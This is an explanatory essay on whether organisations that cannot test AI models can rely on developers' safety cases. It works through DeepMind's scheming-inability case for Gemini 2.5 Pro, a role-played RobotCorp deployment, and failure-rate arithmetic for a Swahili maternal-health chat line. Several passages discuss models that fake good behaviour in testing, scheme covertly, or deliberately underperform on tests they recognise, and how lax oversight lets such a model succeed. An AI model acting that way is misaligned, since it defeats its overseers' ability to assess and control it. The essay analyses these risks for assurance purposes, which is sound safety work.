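# Can deployers who cannot test AI models rely on the developer's safety case?

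## What a safety case is and who has to rely on one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear, rail and aviation companies have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to adopt them. The developer, the company that trains a model and publishes evidence about its safety, tests the model on its own systems and under its own supervision. The deployer is an organisation, such as a clinic, ministry, school or small firm, that puts the model to use for its own users. Most deployers cannot repeat the developer's tests but must still decide whether to use the model, and the developer's safety case may be the most thorough assessment they have.

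### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through a template in which the argument for this claim rests on two smaller ones. The first is that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods, in any realistic setting and even with its safeguards off. The second is that the model brings no risk of new kinds of attack. If both are true, the main claim follows. The evidence for these smaller claims might include tests in which the model fails tasks that stand in for the steps of a real break-in.

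A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in the case. In the cyber example, the testers may have given the model a bare prompt and a single attempt, while a real attacker would surround it with software that lets it run code, keep notes and try again. If that difference matters, the failed tasks no longer show that the model is useless to an attacker. The claim that rests on them then loses its support, even though nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. The developer can test again, change the system, claim less, or acknowledge that the defeater remains unresolved.

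Small doubts about the parts of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated this effect for a fragment of the cyber case with only seven components, all necessary and independent of one another. They needed about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% confidence in the fragment, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the fragment would be about 70%. They suspect that such high confidence in each component will be very hard to reach for judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has far more than seven components.

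The developer also has to state where the claim holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists this scope as one of four components, along with objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches how it might look for a current model. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can reach the model through an API, an interface through which other software sends it requests. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The developer must write a new case once better prompting and surrounding software have improved the model by more than the amount expected in a year. The target is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Such assumptions about setting, configuration and oversight are the conditions of use, and the developer has not shown whether the claim holds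 outside them.

Deployers more often meet a system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model to report test results, known weaknesses and safeguards. A system card can hold much of the evidence that a safety case needs, but Buhl, Sett and colleagues hold that the writer of a safety case must also explain why the evidence gives enough assurance, whereas a collection of results leaves that inference to the reader. A single test result, such as a score of 98% refusals on harmful requests, is evidence, but it supports a conclusion about safety only if the requests resemble real ones, the grader judged the answers correctly, and the other 2% do tolerable harm. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, adds in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that, for all these documents, no outsider can at present confirm that the system under test is the one that customers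 use.

### Inability, safeguards and alignment

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into categories. Much later work builds on these categories, though the names vary somewhat.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is safe because it cannot cause a given harm. The developer typically supports this by showing that the model fails tasks that stand in for the harm, even after extra training meant to bring out the ability.

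In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model may be able to cause harm but claims that refusals, filters (separate models or rules that screen inputs or outputs) or human oversight prevent it. The developer then has to show that neither users nor the model can get around these measures.

In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as the developer intends. The developer has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue in real use, where the inputs differ and a model that faked good behaviour during testing might have a chance to cause the harm.

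The type of argument matters to a deployer because a sound inability argument holds regardless of who runs or monitors the model, while a safeguard argument holds only where the safeguards are in place. Clymer and colleagues want an inability argument to hold even for a model on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out a Google DeepMind safety case on an imaginary robotics company. They observed that the customer acquires the AI without the oversight that made the developer's claim hold.

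Inability arguments carry over best from developer to deployer, but Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues think they will probably stop working for the most capable models. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends this prediction to control arguments as models approach the level of human experts. That would leave alignment arguments, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues knew of no alignment case that a customer could build on.

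### From nuclear plants to AI models

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in the older approach, under which a company satisfied the regulator by following design rules, and safety cases spread through petrochemicals, rail, aerospace and defence. In some of these industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence. The idea reached frontier AI in 2024, with frameworks by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, and a research programme that the UK government's AI Security Institute announced in *Safety cases at AISI*. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each included some version of the idea in their plans for more capable models. DeepMind later published a safety case for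 Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for Risk Reports and for outside reviewers to examine them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and called for mandatory safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

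It is unclear how much of the authority that safety cases have in older industries carries over to AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though practitioners mostly believe they do. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI developers tend to write the case after building the model and to base it on tests that found nothing bad. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only a part of that. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that traditional practice needs clear system boundaries and known failure modes, while an AI model's risks change with later training, the software around it and where it is deployed. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the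 AI Security Institute wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". A deployer that asks for the developer's safety case should therefore expect something partial, such as a risk report, a system card, or a published argument with unresolved defeaters.

### Who can test for themselves

Evaluation capacity is the access, computing power, money, time and expertise needed to test a model and repeat the test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, draw on a standard for outside evaluators which suggests they need at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, enough computing power to explore and try again, time to be thorough, and freedom in how they choose methods and handle results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability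 Evaluations* (2026) lists information about the model as a separate need from access to it. Adan and colleagues also cite research showing that speakers of low-resource languages, those with little digital text for training and testing models, pay more for the same amount of useful output, and that providers' dollar prices make their costs vary with exchange rates.

Repeating a test is harder than running it once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers face very low limits on the number of requests, software faults that appear only after hours of running, and providers that switch to a weaker model without notice under heavy load. An update halfway through testing can make all the earlier results worthless.

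Expertise does not make up for the rest either. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Swahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models, so it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise alone.

Even reading someone else's safety case critically takes staff time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a single case in which six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They still could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model.

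Deployers differ widely in how much testing they can do. A national telecoms company with its own machine-learning team may be able to rerun the developer's tests on its own configuration and compare the results, treating the safety case as a list of claims to verify. A hospital group without such a team might still ask two clinicians to write a hundred questions, put them to the model and read the answers. That would expose frequent errors, though probably not rare ones, and would show almost nothing about how well the model resists a determined attacker. A village clinic or a three-person firm may have nobody to do even this much, so it would have to rely on someone else's assurance or not use the model.

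### What reliance means

Deployers rely on a safety case when they base a deployment decision on it instead of gathering the evidence they would otherwise need. A telecoms company that reads the case but decides based on its own tests has consulted the case without relying on it. Reliance can be partial. A school might accept the developer's evidence on whether a model helps people make weapons, but still want local evidence on whether it explains fractions correctly in Yoruba.

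A deployer can rely on a safety case without trusting it blindly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "warranted deference" for when a decision-maker cannot reconstruct some part of a safety case but understands its role in the whole and has defensible grounds to trust the people who produced it. They ask the decision-maker to record every such gap and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, the decision-maker must close the gap, justify the trust or hold off. This is demanding for a small organisation, but much less so than testing, because it requires judgement about an argument and no computing power.

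Even if a developer is honest, competent and right about its own setting, the conclusion of its safety case may not hold in a clinic that uses a different language, host and safeguards. A deployer that cannot repeat the tests therefore needs to work out which parts of its decision the safety case can settle for its own product and users, and what it has to find out some other way.

### A hypothetical chat line

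A hypothetical district health service in East Africa wants to open a maternal-health chat line in Swahili. Its users would be pregnant women and new mothers, many of them hours from a clinic and some sharing a phone with relatives. They would send short messages through an ordinary messaging app, with misspellings, local words and a little English. A local software firm would connect the app to a language model, either through a developer's API or by renting a server to run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The health service employs midwives, a records clerk and one IT officer. None of them has tested a language model, and the service cannot afford to hire someone who has. The midwives could perhaps spare a few afternoons to read trial answers.

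The service's greatest concern is wrong advice on danger signs. A woman who writes at night that she has a severe headache and sees spots may have pre-eclampsia, a potentially fatal pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure, and she could die if the chat line recommends water and rest. Some women will mention harming themselves, perhaps only indirectly, and the chat line would have to recognize this and bring in a person. The messages are also sensitive because they would link a phone number to a pregnancy or an HIV result, and the messaging company, the software firm and the model's host might each keep a copy.

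These harms differ greatly from those that frontier developers mostly write about. Buhl, Sett and colleagues cover only catastrophic risks because companies' own safety policies do so, and the safety target in their sketch concerns events with a thousand deaths or more. The hypothetical health service would welcome evidence that a model cannot help to build a weapon, but that evidence has no bearing on the woman with the headache, since a model needs no special ability to give her a bad answer. To address her case, the service would need a different claim from the developer's documents, if the developer has made one.

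## Finding out what the developer's safety case claims

A deployer that cannot test a model can still read what the developer has published about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long, and a clinic or a school would have little use for most of its chapters. It helps to look for six things and write them down: the top claim, the exact model version and configuration, the setting, the size of harm considered, the conditions of use, and the doubts the authors admit. A blank entry is also useful because it shows where the developer has promised nothing.

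### Six things to write down

A safety case's top claim is the statement that the rest of the case supports. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case whose top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. This is clearer than most published claims about AI safety. Even so, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that its six reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind meant the claim to cover harm from ordinary mistakes. Many deployers will worry more about such mistakes than about scheming.

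The word "model" can mean the trained parameters alone, or the parameters together with instructions, tools, memory and filters. The reviewers could not tell from the DeepMind paper which of these the claim covered. A deployer needs to know, because products with the same parameters can have different safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical parameters, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted customers get direct access to Mythos. A test on Mythos shows what the parameters can do, but a deployer would need a test on Fable to see what an ordinary customer will encounter.

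The setting is who uses the system and where. DeepMind's claim applies to "internal deployment". The reviewers inferred that this meant use by DeepMind's own staff, but it might also have meant use across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Gmail. A model that can change code in Android can harm far more people than one that helps a research team.

Words such as "severe" and "catastrophic" need a figure for the size of harm they cover. Without one, a reader may mistake a claim about the worst disasters for a claim about all serious harm. DeepMind gave no figure, and the reviewers thought a review was impossible without one, so they set their own at more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

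The conditions of use are often scattered through a document, or missing. Under established standards, an organisation should begin by stating what a system is for, who will use it and under what conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI developers do this unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. A deployer should also note how long a claim is meant to hold. According to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google sets its warning thresholds so that a model below them is unlikely to become dangerous before the next regular round of tests. The reviewers were uneasy about this because some of the abilities that would break DeepMind's safety case also make a product more useful, so the company is working to improve them between tests.

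The doubts that authors admit in a safety case are useful because the authors know where their evidence is weak. A deployer can ask whether each doubt is more or less serious in its own setting. For example, if DeepMind worries that its human overseers might miss something, a company with fewer overseers has more reason to worry.

### An attempt to reuse DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried out DeepMind's safety case on an imaginary customer, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to develop robot software faster and more cheaply. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code written by people, so the new case needs to cover only what the AI adds. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the safety experts who write the new case and the manager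 who has to act on it. They hoped to use DeepMind's work as a component safety case, which covers a single part and can be included in the safety case for a larger system.

DeepMind's argument has two steps. The first is that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people are overseeing it. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both. If both steps are sound, the top claim follows. The six entries show how far this claim was from what RobotCorp needed.

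| To write down | DeepMind's safety case | What RobotCorp needed |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming | The coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months |
| Version and configuration | Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps with tools, memory and filters, perhaps without | Gemini 2.5 with RobotCorp's own software and permissions |
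| Setting | Internal use at Google | Writing code for robots that work beside people |
| Size of harm | "Severe", with no figure; the reviewers assumed more than $1 billion | More than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Conditions of use | Google's oversight | RobotCorp's oversight |
| Doubts admitted | Several defeaters, unresolved | Every defeater resolved, or accepted as a known risk |

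The most serious problem concerns oversight. DeepMind supports its first step by comparing the model with human employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. But a model needs less stealth when people watch it less closely. At a firm where tired reviewers skim the code, a much clumsier model could do damage, and Gemini's low scores on stealth tests would be less reassuring. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that DeepMind's inability argument is really a control argument, their name for a kind of safeguard argument. The safeguard here is oversight, which RobotCorp would not get with the model.

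DeepMind's harm threshold was at least a hundred times too high for RobotCorp. A batch of defective robots that cost $50 million would exceed RobotCorp's $10 million limit without contradicting DeepMind's claim. The reviewers supplied the $1 billion figure for DeepMind's threshold, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but there is little doubt about the gap itself. In other work, DeepMind described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", which cannot reasonably be read as a $10 million threshold.

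The unresolved defeaters mostly concerned the tests behind the second step. Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* that the model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational-awareness challenges. It might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. Tools, memory and accumulated context might also make it stealthier in real use. The human scores that DeepMind used for comparison were noisy, and the situational-awareness tasks covered only a narrow range. DeepMind had raised some of these doubts itself, and RobotCorp's team found no way to resolve the serious ones.

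RobotCorp therefore did not go ahead with deployment. The team first narrowed the plan from general use across the company to a coding agent for product developers. It then sketched the company's own controls, including checks on the agent's code, physical limits on the robots and a way to withdraw the agent's work. Nobody had evidence that these controls would be good enough, so under the team's new plan the head of product development would decide only whether to keep paying for controls and evidence, and could reverse that decision later. The team also planned to delete DeepMind's argument from the next version of RobotCorp's safety case, which would then not rely on DeepMind's safety case at all.

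RobotCorp is fictional, but the obstacles are in DeepMind's published argument, and any outside company that wanted to rely on it would face them. A role-played trial is weaker evidence about what companies do. It cannot show how many customers would notice the obstacles, what their own safety case would cost them, or whether RobotCorp's controls would work. The players were better prepared than most deployers would be, since their backgrounds included safety engineering and their research leader had already led the external review of the same DeepMind case. They also never worked out whether the expected productivity gain was worth the cost of the controls, which a real company would want to know early.

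### Whether the claim held at Google

A deployer whose setting closely resembled Google's would still need to know whether DeepMind's argument works there. The external review casts doubt on both steps. Several of the trial's defeaters came from this review, and Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both, so the review and the trial are not independent.

The external reviewers challenged the first step by looking for cases in which someone under ordinary oversight had caused enormous harm without any stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers'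 own $1 billion threshold, so their objection depends on the CrowdStrike case. That case directly contradicts a premise of DeepMind's argument, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so it would not be enough for DeepMind to reply that an accident does not refute a claim about scheming. The harm was so large because CrowdStrike had access to a system that could push changes to millions of computers, and the usual checks failed.

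On the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. They found only weak support for the stronger claim that the model lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. The evidence is therefore weaker for DeepMind's own use of the model than for its performance on DeepMind's tests, even before considering how customers use it.

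The reviewers praised DeepMind for laying out its argument openly, and they regard the gaps as typical of the field. They had little contact with the company, and some of them had never worked on a safety case. They held the paper to the standard of a real deployment decision. That is harsh if DeepMind wrote the paper only as research, but a deployer that wants to rely on it has to apply the same standard.

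### What newer documents claim

Anthropic's documents from the second half of 2026 contain more explicit claims than a bare list of test results would, and nearly all of these claims concern catastrophes. In its September system card, Anthropic makes three main judgements about the most serious risks. It judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. It rates the risk from automated AI research as low. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that the model acts against its developer's intentions, as low, up from "very low" previously.

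Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. It reads much more like a safety case than a system card does. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Only one heading refers to use outside the company. Under it, Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from external use than from internal use and is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The list contains little else about a customer's own use of the models.

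A deployer needs to check which version and configuration the safety case covers. In Anthropic's standard tests on harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 handled the requests better on claude.ai, the company's chat site, where the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) includes safety instructions. A deployer that uses the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so it cannot assume it will get the better result. Versions also change quickly. Anthropic announced the successors ten weeks later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

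A deployer that picks a cheaper model may have to trace its safety claim through several documents. In the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which it said posed very low risk. It found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying signs of misalignment. Three weeks later, the Risk Report raised the company's risk estimate from very low to low, so a deployer relying on the July assessment would have had to check whether it still held.

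Anthropic concedes in its Risk Report that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might detect tests more often than it thinks. Outsiders have raised other doubts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument did not adequately support that conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment in the newest model but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what test result would have crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Safeguards can also be missing without a deployer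 knowing. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had run contractors' conversations without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Google's July 2025 conclusion about Gemini 2.5 was similar but briefer. The model had not reached the critical level in any area covered by Google's safety framework, and Google inferred that it was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. The documentation OpenAI proposed for training runs could make models safer for everyone, but a customer could not use it to answer a question about a particular product.

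### What they offer on bad medical advice

The same September system card does contain material that matters to a health service, though mostly outside the chapter on catastrophic risk. Anthropic tested how Mythos 5.1 responds to users who mention suicide or self-harm, and the hypothetical chat line has to expect that some of its users will. The card also reports scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that graders mark against criteria written by doctors, and on a second version for professional work. These scores are in the capabilities chapter, alongside coding and office tasks, and Anthropic draws no conclusion about safety from them in its summary.

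The results on factual questions may be just as relevant. When answering from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The two models' net scores, as Anthropic calculates them, are nearly equal. But for a woman with danger signs in pregnancy, a confident wrong answer could be much worse than "I don't know, go to the clinic", so a health service might prefer the older model here. The developer cannot make that choice for every customer, but it can publish the two error rates separately.

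None of this amounts to a claim that the model is safe enough to advise patients. Such a claim would have to include an acceptable rate of dangerous advice, the questions and languages the claim covers, and what happens when the model's answer is uncertain.

### Why developers concentrate on catastrophes

The companies' own safety policies largely set the scope of these documents. Google's framework deals with severe harm from powerful capabilities. DeepMind says it doesn't define "severe" more exactly because it thinks society should decide which harms count as severe. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework for the most serious, catastrophic risks, and it chose to focus its first Risk Report, in February 2026, on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". These risks grow with a model's abilities, so each stronger model calls for a new assessment.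 Anthropic also has a compliance framework for Californian and European rules on the gravest risks, which gives it another reason to document them.

This division of labour also makes practical sense because the developer of a general-purpose model knows very little about most of its thousands of uses. The developer can find out whether the model would help someone make a weapon without knowing who its customers are. But to find out how often a chat line will give a pregnant woman dangerous advice, it needs to know what she asks, in which language, and whether a midwife reads the reply.

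This is a good reason not to promise that a model is safe for every clinic, but it doesn't rule out a smaller claim. For example, a developer could claim that a named version, with a published system prompt, missed no more than a stated share of emergencies in a set of English-language cases. Developers already run tests of roughly this kind. The external reviewers similarly complain that DeepMind never justified leaving out less severe harm. If the only quantified or graded claims are about disasters, the customers least able to test must assess everyday harm on their own.

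Suppose the hypothetical health service considers Fable 5.1 and fills in the six entries for the woman who has a severe headache and sees spots. The IT officer would have to write "none found" under top claim. For the configuration, the officer would note the version and system prompt that produced the health scores. The setting would be a set of test conversations, which may be very different from a two-line message in Swahili, and the size of harm would also be blank. The conditions of use would include the requirements for high-risk uses in Anthropic's usage policy. The doubts would include the company's own statement that the quality of answers varies by language, and the higher number of wrong answers from memory. To fill the blanks, the service could ask the developer, or the software firm that would build the chat line, whether anyone has tested this version, set up as the service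 would use it, on the danger signs of pregnancy, and how often it failed to send the woman to a clinic.

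## Working out which results carry over to a new setting

Suppose the developer answers the hypothetical health service's question by saying that it tested this version of the model on health conversations and found dangerous advice in 0.775% of them, or about one in 130. That figure is an average over the test conversations. The chat line will have different conversations, so the service has to work out what the figure would be for its own users.

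### How a new mix of users changes the failure rate

A system's operating profile is the mix of languages, topics and users that it meets in real use. If an assessor divides this mix into kinds of use that do not overlap, the total failure rate is each kind's share of use times its failure rate, added up over all the kinds:

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Here Q is the total failure rate, each p is the share of one kind of use, and each q is the failure rate for that kind. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses this sum for the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor after various kinds of incident. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. Two people can run the same program and face different failure rates because one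 makes the requests that trigger a fault much more often.

The figures in this example are invented. The developer tested the model on conversations that were 95% English and 5% Swahili, and the model gave dangerous advice in 0.5% of the English conversations and 6% of the Swahili ones. The hypothetical chat line expects 10% of its conversations to be in English and 90% in Swahili.

- Developer's test: 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.775%
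- Chat line: 0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 6% = 5.45%

The chat line's rate is seven times higher, although the model is the same and the developer reported its result honestly.

Before launch, the service can only guess what share of conversations will be in each language. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends using a range for each share, narrowing it as usage records accumulate, and carrying it into the final estimate. If Swahili made up between 80% and 95% of conversations, the chat line's failure rate would be between 4.9% and 5.7%. This small difference matters much less than an error in the 6% failure rate for Swahili would, and that figure comes from the smallest part of the developer's test.

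The service also has to decide whether to count failures per conversation or per woman. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. A woman who used the chat line five times during her pregnancy would have about a 24% chance of receiving dangerous advice at least once, compared with 4% at the developer's published rate. This assumes that each conversation starts afresh and that failures are independent. In practice, if the model misunderstands a woman's condition once, it may well do so again, so fewer women would probably receive dangerous advice, but each of them would receive it several times.

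Some published figures come from tests that do not represent any group of users. Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults, which favour hard or suspicious cases, from tests meant to estimate how often a system will fail in use. The number of faults found is a poor guide to the failure rate in use. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults were of a type that would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Many safety tests of AI models consist of hostile prompts, so a 2% failure rate on one of them could be far above or far below the rate on a chat line.

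### What a single published total can rule out

Developers often publish only an overall failure rate. Suppose the health service knows the 0.775% figure and the 95/5 split between English and Swahili, but not the failure rate in each language. In the worst case, all the failures in the test were in Swahili. The Swahili failure rate would then be 0.775% divided by 0.05, or 15.5%, and the chat line's rate would be 90% of that, about 14%. In the best case, all the failures were in English, and the chat line's rate would be about 0.08%. The chat line's failure rate could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth of the published rate to 18 times that rate.

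The number 18 is the ratio between Swahili's new share and its old one, 0.90/0.05. In general, if S is the largest such ratio for any kind of use, the new failure rate is at most S times the old one:

Q′ ≤ S × Q

This is true because no kind of use's contribution to the sum can grow by more than a factor of S, so the sum cannot either. It depends on the kinds of use not overlapping and together covering everything users do, on the shares being known, and on both settings counting the same things as failures. Each kind must also have the same failure rate in both settings, which is the hardest assumption to check.

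Finally, the test must have included every kind of use that the new setting has. If the developer never tested Swahili, its old share is zero, so the ratio has no limit and the published figure gives no upper bound. The chat line could give dangerous advice in every Swahili conversation without contradicting the developer's result.

The inequality applies to true failure rates, but a test only gives an estimate. Bishop and Povyakalo prove a version for systems that have passed all their tests. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five classes of incident, which gives 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.1% of the time. Only six of those tests are in the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2% of real incidents rather than 0.2%, the upper limit on the failure rate rises 51-fold by their formula, or 40-fold by exact calculation. Adding 300 tests in the rare class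 beforehand, which is 10% more testing, would limit the increase to 2.3-fold.

This result suggests that a developer could make its evidence useful to many more customers by adding a few hundred tests in neglected languages. The proof does not transfer directly to a chat line, though, because it requires independent tests, no failures and a dependable way to recognise a failure. Testers can easily tell whether a reactor has shut down, but two midwives may disagree about whether an answer was dangerous.

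The bound is useful when the mix of users changes only modestly. For a clinic where Swahili made up 15% of conversations, S would be 3 and the failure rate could be at most 2.3%, while the true rate in this example would be 1.3%. For the hypothetical chat line, the bound is 14%, which is too loose to use. The service could not accept a failure rate that high, but the bound is no evidence that the real rate is anywhere near 14%.

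More detailed categories make the problem worse. If Swahili messages about danger signs made up 0.1% of the test and 10% of the chat line's conversations, S would be 100 and the ceiling 77.5%. But broad categories are more likely to mix easy and hard messages, so their failure rates are less likely to stay the same in a new setting. The developer could avoid this trade-off by publishing the failure rate and the number of tests for each kind of use. A deployer could then use its own shares to calculate the sum directly.

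### When the rate changes within a language

Even a separate figure for Swahili may not carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can apply an experiment's result to a different population, which they call transportability. In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures how well a treatment works in each age group. New York's population is older, so the researchers weight each age group's result by that group's share of New York's population. This is the same kind of calculation as for the chat line, and it is valid if people of the same age respond to the treatment alike in both cities.

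Now suppose the researchers recorded each person's language skills instead of their age. Language skills don't influence the treatment, but they vary with age. If New Yorkers score differently, they may be older, in which case the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. Or they may be the same age but have learned the language earlier in life, in which case the result applies unchanged and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded data are the same either way. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion", because it depends on why the populations differ.

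The label "Swahili" could mislead the health service in the same way. Suppose the developer's Swahili conversations were professional translations in full sentences, while the chat line receives short, informal messages. If the model fails mainly on Swahili medical vocabulary, the 6% figure might carry over fairly well. If it fails mainly on short or misspelled messages, the rate on the chat line could be much higher. The rate could also be lower if the translators introduced confusing phrases that no user would write. *More Agents, More Reliable?* suggests dividing uses by whatever predicts difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available to the model. For the chat line, message length and spelling might matter as much as language.

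Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to draw a diagram of the causes and mark each one that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a cause unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. If the researchers mark every cause, nothing carries over and they must start again. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that scientists like to list threats to their conclusions in public but keep their assumptions private, since an explicit assumption invites criticism. A developer's warning that quality varies by language is one such threat. A deployer could do more with an explicit assumption, such as that the Swahili failure rate is the same for ten-word messages as for the longer ones in the test. The midwives could look at some trial messages and judge whether that is plausible.

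Their theory has limits here because it was developed for the effects of treatments and assumes that someone knows which causes differ between the two settings. The health service does not know this about a language model, and the developer may not either.

The operating profile is also hard to predict. Bishop says in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* (2017) that engineers can specify one only in "highly constrained situations" such as nuclear protection, where a safety analysis estimates how often each type of incident will occur. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), past conversations alone cannot determine what users will write next, because that also depends on the model's replies and the interface design. If the hypothetical chat line opened by asking about headaches and bleeding, users would probably report more emergencies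 than if it opened with "How can I help?". The service's records of calls to its midwives would be a reasonable starting point, but the chat line would change what people ask.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. This is a reason for the health service not to assume that a high score means a low failure rate, although the study doesn't show how often its own model would give such answers.

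### What each type of safety argument depends on

A change of users alters the shares in the sum, but a change to the system, such as a new tool or a missing filter, can alter every failure rate at once, which reweighting cannot correct. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate always depends on the testing as well as the model, including how the testers tried to provoke the harm, how they scored the answers, what kind of attacker they had in mind and how they chose the prompts. How much this matters to a deployer depends on the type of argument the developer makes.

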